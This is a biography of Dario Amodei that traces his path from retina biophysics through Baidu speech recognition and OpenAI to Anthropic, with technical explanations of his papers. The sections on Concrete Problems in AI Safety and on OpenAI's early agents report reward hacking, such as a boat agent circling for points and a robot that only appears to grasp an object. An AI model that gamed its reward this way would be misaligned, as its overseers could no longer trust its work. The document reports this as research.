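# Dario Amodei: a professional biography, from biophysics at Princeton to chief executive of Anthropic

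## Physics, the retina and cancer proteins, 2001–2014

Dario Amodei (born in San Francisco in 1983) is an American physicist turned artificial intelligence (AI) researcher. He leads Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, programs that learn from text to write and answer questions. He founded the company with six former colleagues in 2021. It began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at a value well above $1.5 trillion, according to ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026).

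| Years | Institution | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2004 | California Institute of Technology (Caltech) | Undergraduate |
| 2004–2006 | Stanford University | Undergraduate, degree in physics |
| 2006–2011 | Princeton University | Doctoral student in physics |
| 2011–2014 | Stanford University School of Medicine | Postdoctoral researcher |
| 2014–2015 | Baidu | AI researcher |
| 2015–2016 | Google Brain | Senior research scientist |
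| 2016–2020 | OpenAI | Head of a safety team, later vice president of research |
| 2021– | Anthropic | Co-founder and chief executive |

### From theoretical physics to biology

Amodei made the US Physics Olympiad team in 2000, while still at school. The dot-com boom did not interest him. "I was interested in discovering fundamental scientific truth," he told the technology publication Big Technology in 2025. He entered Caltech in 2001, according to 凤凰网's *Claude创始人的魔幻半生* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times profile. Friends remember him asking in earnest, at Caltech, how many chickens' lives equal one human life. In March 2003 he wrote in the student newspaper, attacking classmates who opposed the coming Iraq war but would not "give one millisecond of their time" to stopping it.

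He transferred to Stanford in 2004, took his physics degree there in 2006 and went on to Princeton as a theoretical physicist. That same year his father, Riccardo, died after a long illness. Big Technology, which interviewed Amodei and people close to him, reports that the death led him to move his graduate work to biology because he wanted to work on human disease. Within four years a new treatment took his father's illness from about 50 per cent fatal to 95 per cent curable. Amodei said that whoever found the cure saved many people but, had it come sooner, "could have saved even more".

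This story calls for some caution, because Amodei told it almost twenty years later, while angrily rejecting the label "doomer", and it supports his claim that he wants science to go faster. The research he then did also had no direct bearing on his father's disease. But the change of field is documented. Princeton University's *Time magazine's TIME100 artificial intelligence list honors six Princetonians* (2023) describes his doctorate as one in physics with a focus on biophysics, under Michael Berry, who ran a laboratory that studied the retina, and William Bialek, a theoretical physicist who works on living systems. In 2007 he won a Hertz Fellowship, which supports doctoral students in the sciences. In the Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei* (2024), he credited it with opening doors at every point in his career.

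His interest in AI began outside the laboratory. At Princeton he read Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who forecast a "singularity" in which machine intelligence outgrows human intelligence, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the same prospect and its dangers. He became a supporter of transhumanism, the use of technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. From 2008 he was also active on the email lists and forums of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities by how much good a donation does. That brought him close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. 凤凰网 notes that he has publicly said he shares some of the movement's ideas but is not an effective altruist.

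### Recording every cell in a patch of retina

Neurons, or nerve cells, signal to other cells with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A given cell's spikes look much alike, so the information lies in which cells fire and when. An electrode close to a neuron picks up its spikes as small jumps in voltage, and an electrode array, a grid of electrodes, records many cells at once.

For most of the history of neuroscience, researchers recorded neurons one at a time, which shows what a single cell responds to but not what a group does jointly. Studying a group requires recording nearly all its cells, because a few missing ones can distort how the rest appear to relate. The retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the few places where this is feasible. An experimenter can press the tissue onto a flat recording array so that its output cells, the ganglion cells, lie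 against it, and each small spot in the visual scene maps onto a single patch of these cells. In the salamander, two ganglion cells carry overlapping information if they are within about 200 micrometres of each other, and a circle of that radius holds roughly 200 cells. Recording those 200 captures everything the brain receives about that spot. Stephanie Palmer, who was at Princeton at the same time as Amodei, told Big Technology that he "wasn't trying to be an ophthalmologist" and that the attraction was the complete population of cells.

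Existing dense arrays had only about 30 electrodes and covered too little tissue to record a complete neural population, while recordings with larger arrays had captured only one or two cell types completely. In *Mapping a Complete Neural Population in the Retina* (2012), Marre, Amodei and colleagues described an array that was both dense and large, with 252 electrodes, each 6 micrometres across, set 30 micrometres apart on a square grid. They patterned the array with a single photographic mask on ordinary equipment, whereas earlier arrays had required several masks or an electron beam.

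Each spike shows up on several electrodes, and each electrode picks up several cells, so the spikes then had to be assigned to individual cells. *Fast, Scalable, Bayesian Spike Identification for Multi-Electrode Arrays* calls this "spike sorting" problem a bottleneck for large arrays. The Princeton software first grouped similar spikes and computed a template for each cell, meaning its typical voltage trace across all 252 electrodes over 6.5 milliseconds. It then modelled the raw recording as a sum of templates, each with its own timing and size, plus noise. Because overlapping templates could be added together, the method could separate two cells that fired at the same time. A person still had to split about a fifth of the templates by eye. By staining and imaging the tissue, the team showed that they had detected up to 95 per cent of the ganglion cells over the array. One group of these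 cells responded reliably to films but had no measurable receptive field (the region of the scene, and the pattern of light in it, that normally drives a cell).

Marre and colleagues state that Amodei and Olivier Marre contributed equally. They credit Amodei with helping to design and perform the research and write the paper, but not with analysing the data. That fits Big Technology's account of a student so dissatisfied with the available sensors that he co-invented a better one, which was unusual in Berry's laboratory. Others have since recorded at a much larger scale. *A very large-scale microelectrode array for cellular-resolution electrophysiology* reports spikes on 34,187 electrodes at once in a mouse retina.

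### Maximum entropy models

Amodei titled his 2011 thesis *Network-Scale Electrophysiology: Measuring and Understanding the Collective Behavior of Neural Circuits*. The array provided the measurements, while the understanding of collective behavior came from Bialek's side of the collaboration. *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons* (Tkačik, Marre and colleagues, 2014) presents that understanding most fully, and lists Amodei third of six authors.

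The experimenters showed a salamander retina a 19-second film of swimming fish and water plants 297 times. They kept the 160 cells that fired most consistently and built models of groups of up to 120. They divided time into 20-millisecond bins and recorded only whether each cell fired in each bin. A group of 120 cells has 2^120 possible patterns of firing and silence, about 1.3 × 10^36. Each showing gave 953 bins, so the 297 showings gave about 283,000 observed patterns. About 118,000 patterns occurred exactly once. Nobody can estimate a pattern's probability from one occurrence, let alone the probabilities of patterns that never occurred.

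A maximum entropy model avoids this problem because it needs only a chosen set of measured averages. It is the least structured probability distribution that reproduces them. With no measurements, that distribution makes every pattern equally likely. If the averages are the cells' firing rates, the model's cells fire independently, each at its own rate. If the averages also include how often each pair of cells fires together, the cells depend on one another, but only as much as the pair measurements require. "Least structured" means having the greatest entropy, −Σ P log P, among all distributions that match the averages. Entropy is largest when probability is spread most evenly.

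The answer to that problem always has the same form:

P(σ) = (1/Z) · exp(−E(σ))

Here σ is a pattern, with σᵢ = +1 if cell i fires and −1 if it stays silent, and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to one. E is an "energy": patterns with low energy are common and patterns with high energy are rare. In the preprint of the study, Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2013), in *Searching for collective behavior in a network of real neurons*, wrote the energy of their full model as a sum of three terms, which in slightly simplified notation is:

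E(σ) = −Σᵢ hᵢσᵢ − ½ Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ − V(K)

The numbers hᵢ control the firing rates. A cell that seldom fires has a negative hᵢ, which lowers the energy when the cell is silent. Each Jᵢⱼ applies to a pair of cells, and a positive Jᵢⱼ lowers the energy when both fire or both stay silent. The factor of ½ corrects for the sum counting every pair twice. K is the number of cells that fire in the bin, and V(K) raises or lowers the probability of every pattern with K active cells.

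The first two terms are the same as the Ising model of a magnet, where h is an outside magnetic field and J is the interaction between atoms. Because the equations are identical, sixty years of methods for magnets can be applied to neurons. However, the authors warn against reading the Jᵢⱼ as physical connections between cells.

A computer finds h and J by repeated adjustment, because no formula gives them directly from the data. It starts with some values, simulates the model, compares the model's averages with the measured ones and changes the values until the averages agree. For 120 cells there are 120 firing rates and 120 × 119 / 2 = 7,140 pairs, so the pairwise model has 7,260 averages to match, and V(K) adds about 120 more. The 283,000 bins are enough to estimate these, even though only about 37 per cent of the bins count as statistically independent. To check for overfitting, Tkačik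 and colleagues fitted the models on 277 showings of the film, tested them on the other 20 and found that they did equally well on both.

### What the models found, and the dispute over them

A model based on firing rates and correlations between pairs of cells is enough to describe groups of ten cells, but it starts to fall short at 40. Ten cells out of 40 fired in the same time bin about 10,000 times more often than they would have if the cells were independent. The pairwise model accounted for much of that excess, but did not account for the rarest, largest coincidences. At 100 cells, its estimate of the probability that every cell was silent was off by a factor of nearly three.

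Averages over pairs only loosely constrain events that involve the whole patch, and the real cells all fall silent together more often than the pairwise model predicts. Adding the correlations among triplets would take 161,700 more parameters for 100 cells, while adding the global term V(K) takes about 100 and removes most of the error. V(K) roughly halved the error in predicting triplet correlations, which the fit had not used. The error in the predicted chance that two random moments show exactly the same pattern fell from 88 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Inhibitory cells that connect to nearly every cell in the patch could account for this global term, though the study did not look for them.

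The most interesting result, to my mind of the physicist at least, would be how far the cells duplicate one another.

The model predicted when a given cell would fire from the activity of the other neurons alone, with no information about the film, and its average correlation was about 0.8. A brain area that receives only some of the fibres from this patch therefore still gets most of the information. This is hard to reconcile with the long-standing idea that the retina removes redundancy before it sends signals to the brain. The firing patterns also clustered. The cells almost never repeated an exact pattern from one showing to the next, but at the same moment of the film they kept returning to the same "valley" of low energy.

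Tkačik and colleagues answer two objections that critics had raised to such models. The first is that neurons are silent most of the time (in this experiment a cell fired in about 3 per cent of bins), and a simple maximum entropy model will fit almost any distribution that sparse, at least for small groups, so a good fit would be little evidence about the retina. The best evidence against this objection is the model's accuracy at 120 cells on quantities outside the fit. The second objection is that the models work only because correlations between cells are weak, so the group is never far from independent. The reply to this is strong, because models that assumed weak interactions were easy to tell apart from the data with as few as 15 cells. A second retina, shown a random checkerboard, also needed the V(K) term.

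The evidence for the valleys is weaker, as the authors concede, because nobody can measure the true energy landscape and the valleys might depend on the form of the model. *Error-Robust Modes of the Retinal Population Code* gives them some support. It fitted a different model to about 150 salamander cells and again found collective modes that were far more reliable across repeated showings than individual patterns were.

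In *The simplest maximum entropy model for collective behavior in a neural network* (2012), Tkačik, Marre and colleagues, including Amodei, kept only the V(K) term and concluded that the retina sits very close to a critical point, the kind of point at which a material changes phase. That claim remains open. It rests on extrapolating from at most 160 cells to infinitely many, and two years later the group still listed criticality as a question to settle. Bialek has continued the wider programme, most recently with Leenoy Meshulam, with whom he reviewed it in light of far larger recordings in *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024).

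### Berry's verdict and the thesis prize

Berry told Big Technology that Amodei was the most talented graduate student he ever had. He also thought Amodei was a poor fit for academic life, because it rewards individual achievement and Amodei cared about technological progress and teamwork. "I think internally, he was kind of a proud person," Berry said, and he guessed that Amodei had been used to praise he didn't get at Princeton. The Daily Princetonian's *'Very sharp, very ambitious'* (2026) collects the memories of his professors and fellow researchers.

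The Hertz Foundation awarded Amodei its Thesis Prize, almost certainly in 2011. The foundation's profile of him, *Dario Amodei, PhD*, gives the year as 2012 in one place and 2011 in another, but an older copy of the profile and the foundation's 2024 article about him both give 2011.

### Tumour proteins and the turn to AI

In 2011 Amodei returned to Stanford, this time to the medical school, as a postdoctoral researcher under Parag Mallick. He studied proteins in and around tumours, looking for ones that could reveal metastatic cancer cells, which spread to other parts of the body. His main tool was mass spectrometry. Researchers using this method usually cut the proteins in a sample into fragments, give the fragments an electric charge and measure their mass relative to that charge. Software then identifies the proteins they came from. According to the Hertz Foundation, Amodei applied the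 method to the search for cancer biomarkers (measurable signs of disease) and to network models of the proteome, the full set of proteins in a cell.

He also stayed involved in neuroscience. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft and colleagues, 2013) examines the physical limits on recording from ever more neurons, a problem he had worked on at a smaller scale with his array. Amodei is the seventh of its eighteen authors.

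Amodei's work on proteins convinced him that biology was too complex for small numbers of people to understand. The complexity "felt like it was beyond human scale", he told Big Technology, and to understand it all "you needed hundreds, thousands of human researchers". Machine learning, in which programs improve from data instead of following rules that a programmer writes out, was starting to produce striking results. He experimented with it and came to think that it might one day do the work of those thousands of researchers. He therefore gives the same medical motive for entering AI as for entering biology. In November 2014 he joined the Chinese search company Baidu, which hired him partly because of code he had written at Stanford.

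Four terms from this new field recur throughout his later career. A neural network, in the machine-learning sense, is a program made of many simple connected units, loosely inspired by neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable settings, called parameters, then adds up the results and passes on a new number. Training is the process of finding good values for the parameters. The program processes an example, and a procedure measures how wrong the output is and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. This repeats a vast number of times. (Fitting the h and J of the retina model was a similar process on a smaller scale, with some 7,000 parameters.) Compute is the amount of calculation that training or running a network takes. Amodei later built a career on the hypothesis that, with more compute and more data, even fairly simple programs improve "at all kinds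 of cognitive tasks across the board", as he put it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic*.

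## Speech recognition at Baidu and safety research at Google Brain, 2014–2016

Before joining Baidu, Amodei considered founding a start-up and then leaned towards Google, which had a well-funded AI group called Google Brain, according to Big Technology. But Baidu had given $100 million to its new chief scientist, the prominent machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who was recruiting for a laboratory in Silicon Valley. Ng contacted Amodei, who applied.

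The team didn't know what to do with Amodei's application. Greg Diamos, an early member, recalled that from their point of view his background "was in biology. It was not in machine learning". Diamos then read the code Amodei had written during his postdoctoral work at Stanford and urged the others to hire him, because he thought anyone who could write it had to be an amazingly good programmer.

Amodei had read about AI since 2005 but had thought it was far off. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that he changed his mind because of AlexNet, a neural network that in 2012 recognised objects in photographs far better than its rivals. At Baidu he joined a laboratory that Y Combinator (2017) later described as working on AI that would affect at least 100 million people. He was told to help build the best speech recogniser possible. The team had plenty of recordings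 and plenty of GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. Amodei considers this lucky because he only had to make the system work, while a postdoc has to come up with an idea that looks clever and new.

### How Deep Speech 2 turned sound into text

Speech recognisers of the time were chains of separately built parts, including models of speech sounds and pronunciation, and engineers had to rebuild much of the chain for each new language. In *Deep Speech 2* (2015), Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues replaced most of the chain with a single neural network trained on recordings paired with transcripts.

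The input is a spectrogram, a grid of numbers giving the strength of each frequency in each short slice of the recording. The first layers of the network are convolutional, meaning that they slide the same small detectors across the whole grid, so they can pick out a sound wherever it falls. Recurrent layers come next and carry information from one moment to another. At each time step t, a recurrent layer combines its new input with its own previous output:

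hₜ = f(W·xₜ + U·hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the input from the layer below, hₜ₋₁ is the layer's output one step earlier, and W, U and b are parameters. The function f turns negative values into zero and caps large ones at 20. Each layer also runs through the recording from end to start and adds the two results, so later sounds can help identify earlier ones. At every time step, the last layer assigns a probability to each possible character. In the basic English version, these are the 26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and a "blank", which stands for no new character.

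Training such a network poses a problem, because a transcript gives the words but not the moment at which each letter occurs. Marking those moments by hand for thousands of hours of speech would be hopeless. The team used an existing method that needs no such marks, connectionist temporal classification (CTC). To turn a string of CTC outputs into text, one merges repeated characters and then deletes the blanks. Over three time steps, the word "at" can therefore arise in five ways: aat, att, –at, a–t and at–. CTC multiplies the probabilities along each path, adds up the five products and adjusts the parameters to make the total larger. In symbols, training minimises

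L = −log Σ Πₜ p(ℓₜ | x)

where x is the recording, ℓₜ is the character at time t on one path, the product runs over the time steps and the sum runs over every path that yields the correct transcript.

A separate language model, built from counts of word sequences in 250 million lines of web text, then helps choose among the possible transcripts. A reviewer for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, objected that the title's term "end-to-end" does not really describe a system with a separate language model. The objection is fair, since the language model cut the share of wrong words from 14.9 to 9.5 per cent in one nine-layer version.

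Moving to Mandarin took little extra work. The team changed the network's output to a choice among about 6,000 characters and based the language model on characters instead of words. They didn't have to write rules for tones or build a pronunciation dictionary. The English system learned from 11,940 hours of speech and the Mandarin system from 9,400. One training run would have taken three to six weeks on a single GPU, so the team split each run across 8 or 16 GPUs and finished in three to five days. The shorter runs let them try many more designs.

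### Against human transcribers

The standard measure for English is word error rate, which is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, omits or adds, as a percentage of the words spoken. For comparison, the team paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to transcribe the same clips. Two workers transcribed each clip, and the team counted only the better transcript.

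| English test | Deep Speech 2 (% error) | Human workers (% error) |
|---|---|---|
| News articles read aloud (1992 set) | 3.60 | 5.03 |
| Audiobooks, easier set | 5.33 | 5.83 |
| Audiobooks, harder set | 13.25 | 12.69 |
| Indian accents | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| American and Canadian accents | 7.55 | 4.85 |
| Real background noise | 21.79 | 11.84 |

The system matched or beat paid workers on clean, read speech, but made nearly twice as many errors as the workers on speech from a noisy café or bus. In Mandarin, it got 3.7 per cent of characters wrong on 100 short queries, against 4.0 per cent for five people working together. That difference means very little on so few queries, but the system's lead over one person on 250 queries, with 5.7 per cent wrong against 9.7, is more convincing.

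Deep Speech 2 lists its 34 authors alphabetically, according to a note on its first page, so its citation as "Amodei et al." isn't evidence that it was his project. The first Deep Speech already used a single network trained with CTC, and the team published it without him as an author. By his own account, Amodei varied the number of layers, the length of training and the amount of data, and watched what happened.

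### Error against hours of training

One experiment in the paper bears directly on Amodei's later career. The team trained the same 68-million-parameter network on random samples of the English data and measured its error on ordinary and noisy speech.

| Hours of training speech | Ordinary speech (% error) | Noisy speech (% error) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.23 | 50.97 |
| 1,200 | 13.80 | 22.99 |
| 2,400 | 11.65 | 20.41 |
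| 6,000 | 9.51 | 15.90 |
| 12,000 | 8.46 | 13.59 |

Amodei and colleagues summarise this as a power law in which error falls by about 40 per cent for each tenfold increase in data. Under a power law, error = a × hours⁻ᵇ, so every tenfold increase should remove the same fraction of the error. The table fits this only in part. Error on ordinary speech fell by 53 per cent (1 − 13.80/29.23) from 120 to 1,200 hours, and by 39 per cent from 1,200 to 12,000 hours. For noisy speech the falls were 55 and 41 per cent. The paper's figure is therefore accurate for the second tenfold increase but too low for the first. The exponent b for ordinary speech dropped from about 0.33 to 0.21, but in a true power law it would be constant.

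So the returns were shrinking somewhat faster than the summary implies. This may be because the network stayed the same size while the data grew a hundredfold. In a separate test, enlarging one type of network from 18 million to 100 million parameters cut the error on ordinary speech from 10.59 to 7.78 per cent. Amodei has since said that model size, data and training time have to grow together, comparing scaling to a chemical reaction that stops when one ingredient runs out. Too small a network would produce a data table much like Baidu's, but the experiment can't show whether that was the cause.

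The error still fell at every step, without anyone having to invent anything new. Amodei told Big Technology that the work affected him deeply because of "these very smooth trends". Diamos called it the most significant discovery he had seen in his life. Amodei's recollection is less precise than the table. In *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days" and that he and his colleagues had an informal sense that more data, bigger models and longer training gave better results. Somebody on the team did measure the effects of at least data and model size, but the general lesson was still an impression at that point.

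The impression also came only from speech, and Amodei says he first assumed the pattern might be a quirk of that field. He credits beginner's luck for his noticing it, since experts kept telling him that the field lacked the right algorithms. The same ICML reviewer found the paper interesting but saw "very little in terms of novelty" in it. Shortly before OpenAI began, Amodei met Ilya Sutskever, one of its future founders, who told him that "the models, they just want to learn". Amodei took this to mean that what he had seen in speech was general. If so, researchers could forecast progress by extending a curve, without waiting for a breakthrough, and very capable systems might arrive sooner than most of them thought. He and his colleagues did not put exact numbers on the idea until 2020.

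The steady improvement in Baidu's speech systems already worried Amodei. According to 凤凰网, Diamos remembered him often working through the night, arguing technical points to the end and, around 2015, warning colleagues that AI might quickly catch up with the human brain and escape its developers' control. Ng, his boss, had seen the same speech results but disagreed publicly. In September 2015 he told Fortune (2015) that the "super-intelligence hype is overblown". He argued that existing systems learned to map an input to an output from labelled examples, a very narrow form of learning, and that nobody had yet found the right ideas for the other kinds.

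### The laboratory, the dinner and Google

Amodei left Baidu in October 2015 after less than a year there. *Deep Speech 2* appeared two months later. Big Technology reports that the team's success led factions inside the company to fight over the technology and resources, that powerful figures in China interfered, and that talented people left and the laboratory "fell apart". Ng declined to comment. "Fell apart" probably overstates how suddenly the laboratory declined. It seems more likely that many researchers left while the laboratory continued, since Ng was still chief scientist in March 2016 and Y Combinator interviewed Adam Coates as the laboratory's director in August 2017.

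As the team was breaking up, Elon Musk invited Amodei and several other leading researchers to dinner at the Rosewood hotel in Menlo Park. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Sutskever also attended. Musk feared that Google would gain control of AI, and he decided to fund a competitor, which became OpenAI. According to 凤凰网, Amodei had admired Musk since his student days, had exchanged emails with him around 2007 and had seriously considered joining SpaceX. But he was unsure about such a new organisation, and he went to Google Brain instead.

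He stayed at Google for about ten months and, according to Big Technology, felt stuck in a large, slow-moving company. The same profile dates his interest in safety to this period, which is hard to reconcile with the warnings Diamos remembers from Baidu. Perhaps he was already worried at Baidu and began to treat safety as a research subject at Google.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) appeared in June 2016. Amodei and Chris Olah, also at Google Brain, are listed first and marked as equal contributors. Their co-authors were Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley, John Schulman at OpenAI and Dan Mané at Google Brain. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic with a group that included Olah and Jared Kaplan, who is thanked in the paper's acknowledgements for helpful discussions.

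The paper is about accidents, which it defines as unintended harm that results from poor design. Many of its examples involve reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. An imaginary office-cleaning robot illustrates five problems.

The first problem is negative side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across the room will knock over a vase in its path if that is quicker, and its designers can't list everything it should avoid breaking. Penalising any change to the surroundings would discourage this, but the robot would then also try to stop people from changing things. It works better to penalise only differences from what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing can also cause harm, for instance when the robot is halfway through carrying something heavy.

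Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the intended job. If a cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can turn off its cameras. If its designers measure cleaning by how much bleach it uses, it can pour bleach down the drain. Programs were already exploiting glitches to win video games, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" described such behaviour as likely to become more common as agents and their surroundings grew more complex. An agent with enough freedom of action could also tamper with the sensor or circuit that computes its reward.

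Scalable oversight concerns goals that take too much effort to check often. Judging the robot's work properly could require a person to inspect the office for hours, which isn't practical after every training attempt. The robot therefore has to learn from a few careful judgements and many clues that are easy to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. The discussion draws heavily on an earlier informal essay from Christiano's blog.

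Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error when some errors are disastrous. A cleaning robot, for example, should try different ways of mopping, but it should never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.

The last problem, distributional shift, arises when a system meets conditions unlike those it was trained in, as when a robot trained in factories uses harsh chemicals in an office. A good system would still perform well, or at least detect that it might not. This part of the paper reflects Amodei's previous job most clearly. The paper notes that some of its authors had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings fail on noisy ones while remaining highly confident, and it cites *Deep Speech 2* for a partial remedy, training on many kinds of data. It also proposes, as an experiment, building a speech recogniser that detects when it is uncertain.

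Much of the earlier public discussion of AI accidents had centred on superintelligent machines, as in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), Amodei and colleagues argued that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" and that doing so could make the debate needlessly speculative. They restated several of the same worries, including machines that tamper with their own reward, as faults of ordinary machine learning, and suggested experiments that researchers could start at once. This made the subject respectable to people who shared Ng's view of superintelligence. The paper did not address how soon AI might match the human brain, a question Amodei had been raising with colleagues at Baidu. It called the risk of larger accidents "more difficult to gauge" and did not try to estimate it.

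*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the 2016 paper a landmark but lists subjects that other researchers would add, including how to contain an AI system and how to specify human values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) contrasts it with a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, which defines safety more broadly and includes monitoring and the safety of the larger setting in which a system operates, such as its exposure to cyberattacks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real cases to find what the original scheme misses by sorting failures according to where the technical design went wrong. This criticism seems right to the extent that real accidents also involve the people who buy, run and supervise a system. The omission of deliberate misuse was a choice, since the 2016 paper names misuse, privacy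 and fairness as urgent and sets them aside.

By the time *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* appeared, OpenAI was operating, and Schulman, one of Amodei's co-authors, already worked there. Amodei had turned OpenAI down in 2015, but he reconsidered and left Google in 2016 to work on safety there.

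## Research leadership at OpenAI and the break with it, 2016–2020

Amodei joined OpenAI in the summer of 2016, when it was a non-profit laboratory less than a year old and Musk was its main backer. OpenAI's *Team update August* introduced him as a lead author of *Deep Speech 2*. The paper lists its authors alphabetically, so the order of names doesn't show whether he was. Amodei claims to have done most of the paper's machine-learning research in a career summary that Lessie AI seems to have copied from his LinkedIn page.

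According to StrategyBrain, another profile site, Amodei led the AI safety team from July 2016, became research director in September 2018 and was vice president of research from December 2019 to December 2020. Such sites are weak evidence, but two better sources fit the dates given for the first and last posts. In a farewell statement quoted in the forum post *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, Sam Altman, by then chief executive, thanked him for "the past four and a half years". A 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, which the Greek newspaper To Vima republished, describes a November 2019 email in which Altman told the board about Amodei's promotion to vice president.

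### Learning from people's choices

OpenAI's early agents learned by playing video games, and one of them soon produced a real case of reward hacking, a problem Amodei had warned about at Google. He and Jack Clark, who had joined OpenAI the same summer, described it in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). The agent played a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored 20 per cent more on average than human players.

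The trouble is that "race well" is hard to write as a formula, though anyone can recognise it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues, including Amodei, therefore had people judge the behaviour directly. A person watches two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, gives every moment of a clip a number, and the clip's total R is the sum of these. The model turns two totals into a predicted choice:

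P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The predicted chance that a person will prefer clip 1 is 50 per cent if the totals are equal and 88 per cent if clip 1 is ahead by 2. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices people made. Meanwhile, the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of this predicted reward as it can, which produces new clips to compare. To save human effort, the software trains several reward models and mostly shows people pairs of clips on which the models' predictions differ.

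In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The team also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the same trick and got a clumsier flip. On standard simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as giving the agent the true score. Results on the Atari games were mixed even with 5,500 comparisons. Agents could also exploit this method. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

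This technique is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Amodei's website describes him as "the co-inventor". The author list gives that some support, since he was the last of six authors, a position that often goes to a senior researcher. Christiano was first, and three of the others worked at DeepMind. But according to the paper, its basic approach follows work from 2012 and 2014 by Riad Akrour and colleagues, who had already learned rewards from people's rankings. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone had trained agents on live human approval in 2009. The 2017 team made the idea work with deep neural networks, on much harder tasks and with little human time. Calling Amodei "the co-inventor" therefore overstates his role, though it would be fair to call him a co-inventor of the modern form.

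Amodei also helped apply the method to language as a co-author of two papers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used it to steer the style of a model's writing. One night, while the researchers slept, a coding error flipped the sign of the reward. Because people had been giving sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model was writing only such text by morning. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with the method to those from a model about ten times larger trained without human feedback.

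### GPT-2 and the staged release

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. In 2018 Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI built GPT, a language model with 117 million parameters. It used the transformer, a type of network that Google researchers had published the year before. GPT-2 followed in February 2019, with nearly the same design but 1.5 billion parameters, and was trained on text from 8 million web pages. With no training on any particular task, it set records on seven of eight standard tests of next-word prediction.

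The GPT-2 that OpenAI announced had only learned to predict text. Ziegler and colleagues published their RLHF experiments on a version of it seven months later. Big Technology seems to confuse the two models when it attributes part of GPT-2's improvement to RLHF.

Radford was the first author of the GPT-2 paper and Amodei the fifth of six. Amodei's website says that he led the model's development, which is plausible for a research director, but To Vima reports that his sister Daniela and Radford led the language project together.

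OpenAI did not publish the full model at first because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in stages.

| 2019 | Largest public version (parameters) |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Many researchers called this a publicity stunt, or objected that it kept outsiders from checking the work. The delay was also easy to get around. In August two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own full-sized copy, which had taken about $50,000 of computing. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also reported a survey in which readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the version half its size. So the delay probably prevented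 little harm, though OpenAI could not have known that in February.

Amodei had already been urging such caution. According to a profile by The Information, translated in 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), he pushed from 2018 for OpenAI to review papers for "information hazards" before publication, because he feared that other countries would learn of major advances or steal them. He wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed them out on paper. His teams made many of their code repositories and chat channels private, although OpenAI staff usually shared everything. One former executive compared the safety team to a priesthood. Amodei recalled in 2023 that GPT-2 had alarmed him, though he did not know whether he was crazy or ahead of his time. The model still made frequent mistakes, but it seemed to him able to reason about almost anything, and he expected it to keep improving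 with more data and compute.

### Scaling laws

At Baidu, Amodei had seen error fall smoothly as the amount of data grew. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., January 2020) quantified the same pattern in language models. Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, and Sam McCandlish led the research. Amodei was the last author and, according to the paper's note on contributions, gave guidance throughout.

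The team trained models from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion and measured their loss. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. When neither data nor training time was holding the model back, the loss followed

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters (leaving out those that merely encode the vocabulary and word positions) and N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³. Similar laws held for data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. The network's shape, such as whether it was deep or wide, mattered very little.

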